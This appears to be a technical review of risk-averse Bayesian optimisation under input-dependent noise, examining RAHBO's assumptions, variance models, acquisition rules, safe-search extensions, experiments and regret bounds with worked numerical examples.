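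The requirement that the variance equal its proxy, which already ruled out option D, also rules out all skewed noise. The condition that defines the proxy can be expanded on both sides in powers of λ. If the variance equals the proxy, the two sides agree up to λ². The next term on the left is proportional to the average cube of the noise, and the right-hand side has no λ³ term. Unless that average is zero, the condition fails for small λ of one sign. Noise is probably skewed when yields are close to the 100% ceiling. The sample variance would still estimate the variance correctly there, but the confidence bounds on f would be too narrow because they should use the proxy, which is larger.

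A further assumption is that the error η in the sample variance is itself sub-Gaussian, meaning that it has a finite variance proxy, and that the user knows this proxy. This fails in the most ordinary case, Gaussian noise. The quantity (k − 1)s²/ρ² then has a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of k − 1 squared standard Gaussian numbers. It follows that

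E[exp(λs²)] = (1 − 2λρ²/(k − 1))^(−(k − 1)/2)

for λ below (k − 1)/(2ρ²), and that the expectation is infinite for any larger λ. A sub-Gaussian error would keep it finite for every λ, so no proxy is large enough. The value 2ρ⁴/(k − 1) is the correct variance of η, but Makarova and colleagues can use it as a proxy only by assuming that η is strictly sub-Gaussian, and η is skewed.

The sample variance is more likely to be far too high than it would be if its error were Gaussian with the same standard deviation. With ten repeats, it exceeds three times the true variance about once in 700 sets, compared with about once in 90,000 for a Gaussian error.

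The assumption can hold for results with fixed limits, such as balanced accuracy, because the sample variance then has limits too. It fails under Gaussian noise, which leaves a gap in the proof, but the search can still work. In a test on a sine function with Gaussian noise, Makarova and colleagues found that RAHBO accumulated less regret than risk-neutral GP-UCB.

The errors must also be independent from one round to the next. In the credit-card test, the five "repeats" for each setting are scores on five validation sets from different periods. If every setting is scored on the same five periods, an unusual period affects all the sample variances together, and more rounds will not average out its effect.

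### Bounding the error instead

Dai and colleagues start from the chi-squared distribution. With n repeats at a point x, the error in the sample variance lies, with probability 1 − a, between

ρ²(x)(q₁/(n − 1) − 1) and ρ²(x)(q₂/(n − 1) − 1),

where q₁ and q₂ are the a/2 and 1 − a/2 quantiles of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For a search of T rounds with up to 𝔹 trials each, they set a = δ/(4T𝔹). The chance that any error in the whole search leaves its interval is then at most δ/4. An error that averages zero and stays within an interval of width W is sub-Gaussian with proxy W²/4, so they use R′ = W/2 as the square root of the proxy.

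Their common interval for all points uses the largest noise variance for its upper end and the smallest for its lower end. The lower end is a negative multiple of the variance, so it must also use the largest variance for the interval to cover the noisiest points. This correction raises R′ by at most half the largest variance.

The method is conservative. With 50 rounds of 50 trials, δ = 0.1 and a largest variance of 1, the corrected interval gives an R′ of about 10.4 for two repeats, 3.7 for five and 2.3 for ten. The standard deviations are 1.41, 0.71 and 0.47, so R′ is roughly five to seven times the typical error, and the part of the confidence width that comes from noise grows in proportion. Dai and colleagues call their value "overly pessimistic" and expect smaller ones to work in practice. They require at least two repeats per point, and five in the plant experiment, where the noise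 is large.

A tighter analysis would use the fact that the right tail of s² falls exponentially, even though it is heavier than a Gaussian tail. *Efficient Function Approximation Under Heteroskedastic Noise* (2025) uses this to bound the sample variance at a single point. For whole functions, *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) derives error bounds under sub-exponential noise, which has to meet the sub-Gaussian condition only for small λ. This class includes the chi-squared error.

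The noise part of their bound is the larger of two terms. The first depends on the sum of the squared weights that the prediction gives to the readings, and it dominates when many readings contribute. The second depends on the largest single weight and widens the bound when the prediction relies on one reading that could have a large error. The theorem assumes that the noise has the same distribution everywhere, but the error in a sample variance grows with the variance, so the theorem would have to be extended before it could replace RAHBO's assumption.

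### The variance or its logarithm

A Gaussian process can take negative values, which are impossible for a variance. In the example with option C, the lower bound on the variance was about −4.9. RAHBO caps only the upper bound, but the rule that chooses the next point uses the lower one. With α = 1, this negative bound would add about 4.9 to C's optimistic score.

Many statisticians model the logarithm of the variance instead. *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* (2025) does so to keep the variance positive, and sets the prior mean to the average log variance. Far from any data, the model predicts a typical amount of noise. RAHBO's variance model has a prior mean of zero, so it predicts no noise there, although with wide bounds.

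Taking logarithms also removes the second circularity. Under Gaussian noise, log s² equals log ρ² plus an error whose distribution depends only on k, so the user can work out how noisy log s² is without knowing ρ.

| Repeats k | Standard deviation of log s² | Geometric mean of s²/ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.22 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

The last column shows a new bias. The sample variance is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. With two repeats, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 28% of the true variance. For Gaussian noise, adding a known constant to each logarithm (1.27 at k = 2) corrects the bias. The constant is different for other noise.

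Taking the logarithm of the sample variance does not make the sub-Gaussian assumption hold either. It shortens the right tail but lengthens the left one, because a sample variance close to zero has a large negative logarithm. A hundred identical results from option D would give a logarithm of minus infinity.

Converting a log variance back to a variance can also produce extreme values. If the log variance has a standard deviation of 1, its two-standard-deviation bounds correspond to variances of 0.14 and 7.4 times the central estimate. *Gaussian Process Regression with Heteroscedastic or Non-Gaussian Residuals* (2012) mentions this tendency and describes an alternative in which the noise standard deviation is the absolute value of a hidden variable. This makes extreme values less likely but allows the noise to be zero.

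Dai and colleagues model the variance itself because their guarantees follow naturally from it, and they leave modelling its logarithm to future work. With few repeats and variances as different as those of A and C, the logarithm seems to me the better practical choice.

### Models that need no repeats

Heteroscedastic Gaussian process models predate RAHBO, and many do not require a fixed number of repeats. Goldberg, Williams and Bishop proposed a scheme in 1998 in which one Gaussian process describes the mean and a second describes the logarithm of the noise standard deviation. The noise level at a point is not observed directly, so the method has to infer it together with the mean. *Gearing Gaussian process modeling and sequential design towards stochastic simulators* (2024) identifies this as the main difficulty, because the number of hidden noise levels grows with the number of observations.

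Kersting and colleagues found a simpler procedure in 2007, which Griffiths, Aldrick and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness to Aleatoric Uncertainty with Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation*, use in a search that penalises noisy settings:

1. Fit an ordinary Gaussian process with constant noise to the results.
2. Estimate the noise at each tested point from the gap between the result and the model's prediction, and take the logarithm.
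3. Fit a second Gaussian process to these logarithms.
4. Refit the model of the results, using the second process to supply the noise at each point.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model until the estimates settle.

Griffiths and colleagues run ten such cycles. Their searches beat random sampling and searches with a constant-noise model on toy problems and two scientific data sets. However, they start with a fair amount of data, with 25 points on the toy problems and 36 and 129 on the scientific data sets.

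Without repeated measurements at the same point, noise and changes in f can be hard to tell apart. Half the squared difference between results at two nearby points has an expected value equal to the mean of their noise variances plus half the squared difference in f. If the noise variance is 0.04 at both points and f differs by 1, the expected value is 0.54, and only the smoothness assumptions can separate the 0.04 due to noise from the 0.5 due to f. Repeats at the same point remove the contribution from f, because f is the same for each measurement.

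Stochastic kriging, which Ankenman and colleagues introduced in 2010, relies instead on sample variances. *Replication or exploration?* (2017) describes the method's calculations as straightforward but notes that it needs a minimum number of repeats. Binois and colleagues combine the two ideas. They give each distinct point one hidden noise level, link these levels through a Gaussian process on the log variance, and fit all parts of the model together. The scatter among a point's repeats helps to estimate its noise level. If a point has only one trial, the estimate depends on neighbouring points and on how close the result is to the predicted mean.

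*Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) finds that existing heteroscedastic models generally perform well with small samples or repeated trials, but become too slow for high-resolution maps. They can easily handle a search with a few hundred trials. An experimenter who uses such a model can use more trials to test new points, but gives up the direct noise measurements that RAHBO's guarantees depend on.

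### When the cause of the variation is known

Iwazaki, Inatsu and Takeuchi (2020), in *Mean-Variance Analysis in Bayesian Optimization under Uncertainty*, study a problem like the farmer's in Nguyen and colleagues' example, with a choice x (the amount of fertiliser) and a random condition w (the weather) whose distribution p(w) is known. In the basic version, the experimenter chooses x, then records the w that occurs at random. In an extension for computer simulations, the experimenter also sets w, choosing the value where the prediction is most uncertain.

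One Gaussian process again predicts f(x, w) for every combination. For a choice x, the mean result is the average of f(x, w) over p(w), and the variance is the average squared deviation from that mean. Suppose an amount of fertiliser yields 6 in dry weather and 10 in wet weather, and 30% of seasons are dry. The mean is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8, and the variance is 0.3 × 2.8² + 0.7 × 1.2² = 3.36. If measurements are accurate, one trial in each kind of weather is enough to calculate both. A farmer who did not record the weather would have to repeat the trial, and even after ten seasons the estimated variance would have a standard deviation of about 31% of the true variance.

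The mean is a weighted sum of values of f, so it also follows a Gaussian process. The variance involves squares and does not, so Iwazaki and colleagues derive its bounds from the bounds on f. Suppose each yield above is known to within 0.5:

1. Averaging the lower and upper bounds over the weather puts the mean between 8.3 and 9.3.
2. The deviation in dry weather is at least 5.5 − 9.3 = −3.8 and at most 6.5 − 8.3 = −1.8. In wet weather it lies between 0.2 and 2.2.
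3. Squaring these limits and averaging over the weather puts the variance between 1.0 and 7.72. (If an interval contains zero, its smallest square is zero.)
4. Taking square roots puts the standard deviation between 1.0 and 2.78. The true value is 1.83.

These bounds are valid but loose. The yields differ by between 3 and 5, and this alone limits the standard deviation to between 1.37 and 2.29. The method loses precision because it combines the lowest yield in each kind of weather with the highest possible mean, even though a low yield would also lower the mean.

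Iwazaki and colleagues maximise a weighted sum of the mean and the negative standard deviation rather than MV(x), but the same steps also bound the variance. They tested the method on a stocking problem in which x is the initial inventory and w describes how customers buy. A simulator calculates the profit, so they could set w themselves. If p(w) is unknown, they suggest estimating it from the conditions observed so far.

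Unlike RAHBO's score, their score does not penalise measurement noise, so it can miss real risk. If soil quality also affects the yield but w does not include it, the model treats the resulting variation as measurement noise, and the score excludes it.

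## Choosing the next point to try

An experimenter with models of the mean and the variance can estimate MV(x) at every point, but still needs an acquisition rule to choose where to run the next k trials. GP-UCB ranks points by the upper bound on the mean, μ(x) + βσ(x), where β sets the width of the bounds. When the noise differs between points, GP-UCB tends to run most of its trials at the noisiest of the good points.

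### Why GP-UCB drifts towards noise

Suppose f has two equally high peaks, so far apart that a trial at one gives no information about the other. The model starts with a standard deviation of 1 at both. After n trials at a peak with noise variance ρ², the model's remaining variance there is

σ² = 1/(1 + n/ρ²).

When the two predicted values are equal, GP-UCB tests whichever peak has the larger σ, which keeps the two σ values close. They match when n/ρ² is the same at both peaks, so the number of trials at each peak is proportional to its noise variance. With variances of 9 and 1, the noisy peak gets 90 of every 100 trials, and the average noise variance over all the trials is 8.2, compared with 5 if each peak were chosen by coin toss.

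Judged by the mean alone, GP-UCB loses nothing here, because the peaks are equally high. A more accurate noise model would not help, because it would narrow the bounds more slowly at the noisier peak and so send more trials there. A model that wrongly assumed constant noise would narrow the bounds at both peaks at the same rate and divide the trials roughly evenly.

In *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, Kirschner and Krause (2018) construct a case without drift. They take a problem with constant noise and give every option a second version with the same mean but more noise. The model uses one mean for both versions, so a trial of either narrows the bounds on both. The upper bound on the mean contains no term for the noise of the coming trial, so GP-UCB scores the two versions equally. Drift therefore requires that noisy trials be the only way to learn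 the height of a noisy peak.

Kirschner and Krause object to this indifference because noisy trials give less information, whether or not the user minds scatter. They measure the information in a trial by ln(1 + σ²/ρ²). With σ = 1, this is 3.26 when the noise variance ρ² is 0.04 and 0.11 when it is 9. Their method weighs the expected loss from a trial against this information, so it favours less noisy points even for a risk-neutral user. A risk-averse user has another reason to prefer these points, and the acquisition rule must account for it separately.

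### An optimistic score

If the user already knows the noise variance everywhere, the change to GP-UCB is small. RAHBO then tests the point that maximises

μ(x) + βσ(x) − αρ²(x).

The bonus βσ(x) shrinks as trials accumulate, but the penalty αρ²(x) does not. In the two-peak example, with β = 2 and a small risk weight of α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 at the noisy peak and 0.1 at the quiet one. The noisy peak therefore gets a trial only while its σ exceeds the quiet peak's by more than 0.4. Its σ falls to 0.4 after 48 trials, so it gets at most 48 trials however long the search continues, as long as the predicted values stay equal. GP-UCB would give it 90% of the trials indefinitely. At α = 1 the penalties differ by 8, and the noisy peak gets no trials.

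When the variance is unknown, Makarova and colleagues replace it with its lower confidence bound. RAHBO tests the point that maximises

ucb_f(x) − α·lcb_var(x),

where ucb_f is the upper bound on the mean and lcb_var is the lower bound on the variance. This is the highest score consistent with both sets of bounds. Writing the bounds out gives

[μ_f(x) − αμ_var(x)] + β_f σ_f(x) + αβ_var σ_var(x).

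The part in brackets is the estimated score. The other two terms are bonuses for uncertainty about the mean and about the variance. The variance bonus grows with α because an error in the variance estimate matters more to a more risk-averse user. Setting α = 0 removes the penalty and the variance bonus, which leaves GP-UCB.

Subtracting the lower bound on the variance protects the search from misleadingly high variance estimates. With few repeats, a point with little noise can easily return a high sample variance. A rule that subtracted the predicted variance might then never collect the trials that would correct the estimate. The lower bound keeps the point as a candidate until more trials, there or nearby, show whether its variance is really high. The opposite error corrects itself, because a point whose variance is underestimated attracts further trials.

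Replacing negative lower bounds with zero would stop them from inflating this score. The bounds would remain valid because variance cannot be negative, but the published algorithm does not include this step.

*Batched Energy-Entropy acquisition for Bayesian Optimization* (2024) compares RAHBO's rule with one that values a trial by the logarithm of the ratio of the model's variance before the trial to its variance afterwards. Under the second rule, noise matters only because it makes a trial less informative, much as in Kirschner and Krause's method. RAHBO penalises noise on an absolute scale, so reducing the variance from 9 to 8 is worth as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.

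### Two points, three answers

Suppose α = 1 and the bounds lie two standard deviations from each prediction. The models describe two candidate points as follows:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.4 |
| Noise variance | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.2 ± 0.2 |
| Estimated score | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Upper bound on the mean (GP-UCB) | **1.4** | 1.3 |
| Optimistic score (RAHBO) | 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 | 1.3 − 0 = **1.3** |
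| Pessimistic score | 1.0 − 0.6 = **0.4** | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |

GP-UCB tries point 1 and RAHBO tries point 2. If the search had to stop now, however, point 1 would be the one to report, because it has the higher pessimistic score. The two points have equal estimated scores, but point 2 has wider bounds. It is worth testing because it could be much better than its estimate, but it is a poor choice for a final answer because it could also be much worse.

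### One round of the algorithm

Before the first round, the experimenter tests some starting points and uses the results to set the kernels. Makarova and colleagues usually spread these points with a Sobol sequence, a standard method for covering a space evenly, and choose the kernel settings that make the starting data most probable.

This example of one round uses the same two points, with k = 10 and no correlation between them. We assume that the error in a sample variance has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the model, which is close to the true value for Gaussian noise with variance 0.2.

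1. RAHBO computes the bounds from all earlier trials and picks the point with the highest optimistic score, which is point 2.
2. The experimenter tests point 2 ten times. Say the sample mean is 0.7 and the sample variance is 0.3.
3. RAHBO adds the sample variance to the variance model. The estimate for point 2 moves from 0.2 ± 0.2 to 0.25 ± 0.14.
4. The new upper bound on the variance is 0.39, so RAHBO gives the sample mean a noise variance of 0.39/10 = 0.039. It also recalculates the noise of every earlier reading from the updated variance model.
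5. RAHBO adds the sample mean to the model of f. The estimate for point 2 moves from 0.9 ± 0.4 to 0.80 ± 0.28.

The optimistic score of point 2 is now 1.08 − 0.11 = 0.97, just below point 1's 1.0, so RAHBO tests point 1 in the next round. If the sample mean had been 1.0, the optimistic score of point 2 would have been 1.12 and RAHBO would have tested point 2 again.

### Tests with equally high peaks

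Makarova and colleagues compared RAHBO with two other methods. One was GP-UCB, which they supplied with a model of input-dependent noise. The other, RAHBO-US, first learns the variance by uncertainty sampling, which means testing wherever the variance model is least certain. It then applies GP-UCB to the mean-variance score, using the predicted variance in place of the true one. It keeps updating the variance model during this second stage but adds no bonus for uncertainty about the variance.

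The simplest test was a sine function of one input with two equally high maxima, one in each half of the range. Gaussian noise was weak in one half and strong in the other. Makarova and colleagues ran 30 searches with each method, each starting from ten random points and running for 60 rounds of ten repeats. GP-UCB concentrated on the noisy half and RAHBO on the quiet half. RAHBO also did well when judged only by the mean of its reported point. This makes sense because the maxima were equally high, and a search can locate a quiet maximum more precisely with the same number of trials.

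The second test used the surface mentioned earlier, with three equally high peaks, where GP-UCB favoured the noisiest. This surface is the Branin function, a standard two-input test function, turned upside down. The searches again started from ten points and used ten repeats, but ran for 150 rounds. RAHBO favoured the quietest peak more consistently than RAHBO-US did, so it had lower regret.

RAHBO-US did worse than RAHBO on Branin even though it had ten extra samples for its first stage. That stage uses uncertainty sampling, which spreads trials over the whole surface, including places where the mean is too low for the noise to matter. RAHBO measures the noise mainly where the score might be high.

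Both tests show that RAHBO can distinguish quiet peaks from noisy ones when the peaks differ only in noise. They don't show whether it balances mean and variance correctly. When the peaks are equally high, the quietest is best at any positive α, so the user never has to make a choice like the one between options A and B, where the noisier option has the higher mean. The searches also took 600 trials on the sine function and 1,500 on Branin, not counting the starting points, which is more than many real experiments allow.

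### The laser and the fraud detector

The simulated SwissFEL laser does involve a trade-off. Makarova and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements from the real machine and used its predictions as f. They tuned the four parameters that affect the pulse energy most. Each search started from 30 points and ran for 200 rounds, and they repeated it 15 times.

GP-UCB again tested noisier settings, and these did not always have a higher mean. In some searches it never tested the settings with the highest pulse energy. RAHBO and RAHBO-US tested much less noisy settings with slightly lower mean energy. The settings that RAHBO finally reported also had a far lower variance than those from GP-UCB and a slightly lower mean. RAHBO also had lower cumulative regret, the measure that matters to the laser's operators.

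In the last test, the search chose three settings for a random forest, a program that classifies cases by combining the votes of many decision trees. The settings were the number of trees (up to 100), their maximum depth (up to 15) and the number of features each split may consider (5 to 28). The data were 285,000 card transactions from two days, 0.2% of them fraudulent. Makarova and colleagues trained each forest on the first half and measured its balanced accuracy on five consecutive portions of the second half, which served as the five repeats. They ran 15 searches of 50 rounds, starting each search from ten combinations of settings.

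The result was less clear than in the other tests. RAHBO and GP-UCB had similar mean errors, though RAHBO's error had a smaller standard deviation. The difference may be modest because there were few frauds. If they occur at a steady rate, each portion contains between 50 and 60. A forest with a constant 80% chance of catching each fraud would still show a standard deviation of almost 0.03 in balanced accuracy from chance alone, which gives a penalty of about 0.07 at α = 100. Settings with similar detection rates would all incur roughly this penalty, so RAHBO could do little to reduce it.

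Together, the five portions also cover only about a day. Makarova and colleagues motivate the test with the example of a bank that needs steady fraud detection over a week, but a forest that performs evenly throughout one day may still fail when the pattern of fraud changes a few days later.

### What the tests can show

Simulation lets a researcher calculate regret and repeat a search many times from different starting points, which would be impractical on a working laser. But the simulated laser has only the difficulties its designers included. A real one may drift over a day, so that morning and afternoon repeats differ for reasons unrelated to the settings. Such drift would violate RAHBO's assumption that the noise is independent from one trial to the next.

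The choice of α also affects the comparison, because regret in these tests depends on the same α that RAHBO uses, while GP-UCB does not use it. If GP-UCB searched perfectly, it would find option A at once and never try anything else. Its regret would be zero at α = 0.05, where A is the best option, but would grow by 7.5 with each trial at α = 1. A researcher can therefore widen or narrow the gap between the methods by changing α, even if neither method searches any better or worse. The comparison with RAHBO-US is fairer because both methods optimise the same score. The separate laser results for mean and variance are also useful because readers can apply their own risk weight to them.

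The four tests show how RAHBO behaves for a given α, but not which α a user should choose. A hand-picked value may not match the preferences of a laser operator or a bank.

Che and colleagues use recorded training runs instead of simulated noise. Their data set covers 19 combinations of a learning program and a task, with 512 configurations for each. A search uses these results instead of new training runs, so the noise is real, but the search can choose only among the recorded configurations. Che and colleagues caution that this is not the same as tuning with fresh runs.

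They rescaled the results, set α = 1 and ranked four methods on each task, with 1 as the best. By simple regret, GP-UCB had an average rank of 3.42, while RAHBO averaged 2.37 with two repeats and 2.42 with 20. The fourth method was their own extension of RAHBO, which varies the number of repeats. The ranks for cumulative regret were similar.

The advantage in speed is less certain. With 20 repeats for both methods, RAHBO needed 133 evaluations on average to halve the regret of the starting points and GP-UCB needed 198, but the standard errors were 16 and 53. Che and colleagues also found that the results depend on α, because a large value can stop the search from exploring configurations with a high mean. If these configurations are also noisy, the penalty outweighs the bonus for uncertainty and the search leaves the region before establishing how high the mean is. This is correct if α represents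 the user's preference, but if the user picked α carelessly, the search may never collect the data that would have changed their mind.

### Penalising noise in expected improvement

Before RAHBO, Griffiths and colleagues had built noise penalties into the expected-improvement rule. For a maximisation problem, their objective is

w·f(x) − (1 − w)·ρ(x),

where ρ(x) is the standard deviation of the noise and w is a weight between 0 and 1. With w = 0.5 the user gives up one unit of mean to remove one unit of standard deviation, and with w = 1/6 they give up five. Because the penalty uses the standard deviation, the weight does not depend on the units.

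Their first rule, aleatoric noise-penalised expected improvement (ANPEI), tests the point that maximises

w·EI(x) − (1 − w)·ρ(x),

where EI(x) is the expected gain at x over the best value so far. The second, heteroscedastic augmented expected improvement (HAEI), multiplies instead of subtracting:

EI(x)·(1 − γρ(x)/√(σ²(x) + γ²ρ²(x))).

The number γ sets the strength of the penalty. At γ = 1, the factor in brackets is 0.68 when the uncertainty σ is three times the noise ρ, 0.29 when they are equal and 0.005 when σ is a tenth of ρ. HAEI therefore penalises a noisy point lightly while the model is uncertain about its mean, but almost excludes it once that uncertainty is small compared with the noise. Because the penalty depends on σ as well as ρ, no value of γ sets a fixed trade-off between mean and noise.

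ANPEI has a different weakness. As a search progresses, expected improvement falls towards zero, even at the best point, because little improvement remains, but the noise penalty stays the same. Suppose w = 0.5 and the search has found a point with mean 10, noise of 0.5 and a remaining expected improvement of 0.05. ANPEI scores it 0.025 − 0.25 = −0.225. A much worse point with mean 0, noise of 0.1 and no expected improvement scores −0.05, so ANPEI tests that one. RAHBO would not choose the worse point, because it weighs the noise penalty against the mean rather than the expected improvement.

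Both rules also use the predicted noise without allowing for error in the prediction. If the model overestimates the noise at a good point, the search may avoid that point and leave the error uncorrected. Griffiths and colleagues leave exploration of the noise to future work, and RAHBO does it by using a lower bound on the variance.

Their toy problems were a sine function and the Branin function, and their two scientific data sets covered soil phosphorus and the energy released or absorbed when molecules dissolve in water. The goal in the soil test was to find a bulk density with little phosphorus and little noise. Measurements with low phosphorus also scattered less, so this test did not require a compromise between the two. In the molecule test, each search added only ten molecules to its starting data. The noise was only about a tenth of the signal, and penalising it helped only slightly.

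*Applications of Gaussian Processes at Extreme Lengthscales* (2023), a later thesis that covers the same work, judges that gain unlikely to be statistically significant. It also reports tests on three artificial functions, each tested with no noise, constant noise and input-dependent noise. With no noise or constant noise, the new rules did about as well as the ordinary ones, so a user who is unsure about the noise risks little by adopting them. With input-dependent noise, the new rules tended to do better, but only with enough starting data. On one function, the searches began with 144 points, and random sampling was still highly competitive.

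ANPEI beat HAEI overall, despite its weakness late in a search. Its results depended strongly on w, and the thesis recommends using the same w in the rule as in the objective. HAEI was less sensitive to γ, but too large a value made it favour low noise over good values of f.

The choice between these rules and RAHBO depends largely on how hard it is to repeat a measurement. According to the thesis, RAHBO is likely to suit experiments in which repeating a measurement is easy compared with setting up a new one. For example, a chemist who has already mixed a solution might measure it ten times in a few minutes. If every repeat requires a fresh synthesis, the methods of Griffiths and colleagues are likely to be more useful, because they can estimate the noise from single trials at different points.

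### Searches with a safety limit

A setting with low noise on average may still be unsafe to try. The wrong controller settings can make a machine vibrate violently, and on a precision machine even one such trial may be unacceptable. *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (König, Ozols and colleagues, 2023) combines RAHBO with GoOSE, an existing method for safe search, and calls the result RAGoOSE.

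RAGoOSE uses a third Gaussian process to model a safety measurement q(x), such as the strength of vibration, which must stay below a limit c. It treats a point as safe if the upper confidence bound on q is no higher than c, with β = 3. The experimenter has to supply a few safe points at the start. Each round then goes as follows:

1. RAGoOSE finds the point with the best optimistic score among those that are safe and those that might turn out to be.
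2. If that point is already safe, the experimenter tests it.
3. Otherwise the experimenter tests a point at the edge of the safe region that could help to show that the desired point is safe. RAGoOSE picks the nearest one.

So the search can move towards a promising region without entering it too early. The precautions apply only to q, and the test points at the edge get no penalty for noise in f. RAGoOSE also assumes constant noise in the safety measurement. If that noise is greater near the limit, the bound on q would be too narrow where it matters most.

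König and colleagues first tried RAGoOSE on an artificial function with three equally good optima. One violated the safety limit, one was safe but noisy, and one was safe and had little noise. They ran 30 searches with each method and used ten repeats per point.

| Method | Noise variance at the final point | Trials over the limit | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGoOSE | 0.011 | 0.03% | 68.6 s |
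| GoOSE | 0.018 | 0.07% | 28.4 s |
| Constrained Bayesian optimisation | 0.016 | 7.90% | 21.4 s |

The penalty for noise led to quieter final points. It contributed little to safety, since GoOSE has no such penalty and almost never crossed the limit either. König and colleagues also compared several values of α and found the lowest final regret at α = 50, but they calculated regret with a risk weight of 50.

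Their next test simulated a motor-driven axis that positions parts in semiconductor manufacturing. They tuned two controller settings and made the noise variance jump a hundredfold when one of them exceeded 1,200. RAHBO's smoothness assumption rules out such a jump. Even so, the searches with α = 100 found settings with good performance and low noise, while those with α = 0 soon found settings that performed well but were noisy. This suggests that the method can tolerate some violation of its assumptions, though one successful simulation does not show that jumps are harmless in general.

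König and colleagues then tuned four settings on the real axis, starting from values that an engineer had found by hand. They wanted to minimise the average position error, so the mean-variance score is −error − α × variance. They ran one search with α = 0 and one with α = 100, each for 100 rounds of ten repeats, and compared the results with those of the controller's built-in tuning routine.

| Source of the settings | Mean error (nm) | Noise variance (nm²) | Score at α = 100 |
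|---|---|---|---|
| RAGoOSE, α = 0 | 2.459 | 0.00919 | −3.38 |
| RAGoOSE, α = 100 | 2.543 | 0.00835 | −3.38 |
| Built-in routine | 4.987 | 0.00583 | −5.57 |

At α = 100, the two searches produced settings with the same score. The risk-averse search reduced the variance by 9%, but its mean was worse by just enough to cancel the benefit. König and colleagues explain that the settings with the smallest errors on this machine were also among the least noisy, so the final result depended little on α. There was also little risk to remove, since repeats differed by only about 0.1 nm and the error was about 2.5 nm.

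The penalty did affect the search itself. With α = 100, RAGoOSE mostly avoided noisy combinations, whereas with α = 0 it tested many of them. That would matter on a machine that has to keep working while someone tunes it. Neither search violated the safety limit.

The built-in routine gave the lowest variance but about twice the error, so a user would prefer its settings only with a risk weight above roughly 970. König and colleagues attribute the improvement over it to their noise model, but other explanations are possible. The built-in routine balances speed of response against stability margins and does not minimise the position error directly. It also left one of the four settings, the acceleration feedforward gain, at zero, while both searches raised it to about 0.8. A comparison with GoOSE on the real axis would have shown how much the noise model contributed.

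To learn about the noise, RAGoOSE needs ten times as many evaluations as a method that tests each point once. A round on the real axis took 32 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the earlier method without a noise model.

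## What can be guaranteed about regret and the final answer

The tests of RAHBO cover a few artificial surfaces, a simulated laser and some tuning tasks, so an experimenter can't use them to predict how it will do on a new problem. A regret bound applies to every problem that meets its assumptions, but the regret in a typical search is much lower than the bound. Makarova and colleagues prove one bound for when the noise variance is known everywhere and another for when it has to be learned. Both depend on the confidence width β and on the maximum information gain γ, which limits how long the confidence bounds can stay wide.

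### Information gain and the confidence width

The information that a series of trials gives about f is

I = ½ Σ ln(1 + σ²(x_t)/ρ²(x_t)),

where σ²(x_t) is the model's variance at the tested point just before the trial. The maximum information gain γ_T is the largest value that I can take for any choice of T points.

Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. The first trial at a point gives an information gain of ½ ln 5 = 0.80. It reduces the model's variance there to 0.2, so a second trial at the same point adds only 0.29, and 100 trials there give 3.0 in total. A hundred trials at points too far apart to be correlated would give 80. With a smooth kernel, a given range contains few points that are uncorrelated with each other, so γ_T stays small.

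The confidence width given earlier remains valid if the information actually gained, I, replaces its maximum γ:

β = B + √(2I + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The first part, the norm limit B, allows for the model's bias towards its prior mean of zero. The second part allows for noise, and it grows with the information gained because the search uses earlier noisy results to choose each new point.

### The bound for a known variance

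Suppose the prior variance is at most 1 everywhere and the noise variance never exceeds ϱ̄². The proof then takes five steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, f(x) stays within μ(x) ± βσ(x) throughout the search. Subtracting the known penalty αρ²(x) gives an upper bound U(x) and a lower bound L(x) on the score.
2. RAHBO tests the point x_t with the highest upper bound. The best point therefore satisfies MV(x*) ≤ U(x*) ≤ U(x_t).
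3. The score of x_t is at least L(x_t), so its shortfall is at most U(x_t) − L(x_t) = 2βσ(x_t).
4. Adding up the rounds gives R_T ≤ 2β_T Σσ(x_t). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σσ(x_t) is at most √(T Σσ²(x_t)).
5. Each σ²(x_t) is at most ln(1 + σ²(x_t)/ρ²(x_t)) divided by ln(1 + 1/ϱ̄²). The logarithms add up to twice the information gained, which is at most 2γ_T.

The result is

R_T ≤ 2β_T √(2Tγ_T / ln(1 + 1/ϱ̄²)),

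which is of order β√(Tγ) for a fixed noise limit. Most of the work happens in step 3. RAHBO can make a large mistake only at a point whose interval is wide, and testing the point narrows the interval. The risk weight α does not appear because the penalty is the same in both bounds and cancels.

The constants in the bound are large. In the earlier example with B = 1 and γ = 5, β was about 5. If the noise variance is 1 everywhere, the bound on the average shortfall per round is then 38/√T, or 3.8 after 100 rounds. A function with B = 1 and positively correlated values cannot vary by more than √2, so the bound gives no information until about 720 rounds. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 144,000 rounds, even if γ stayed at 5. The bound is much more useful for comparing how the regret bounds of different methods grow with T than for planning a real search.

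### The cost of learning the variance

When the variance is unknown, RAHBO needs two sets of bounds, one for f and one for ρ². Each set fails with probability at most δ, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The interval for the score now runs from the pessimistic score, which takes the lower bound on the mean and the upper bound on the variance, to RAHBO's optimistic score. Its width is

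2βσ(x) + 2αβ_var σ_var(x).

In the earlier example with two candidates, the score of point 2 lay between 0.1 and 1.3. The mean contributed 0.8 of that 1.2 width, and the variance contributed 0.4. RAHBO chose point 2, and by step 3 its shortfall was at most 1.2.

The other steps go through separately for each part of the width. Makarova and colleagues also count each round's shortfall k times here, because a round uses k evaluations, although their definition of cumulative regret counts it once. The bound becomes

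R_T ≤ 2βk√(2Tγ̂_T / ln(1 + k/ϱ̄²)) + 2αβ_var k√(2TΓ_T / ln(1 + 1/η̄²)).

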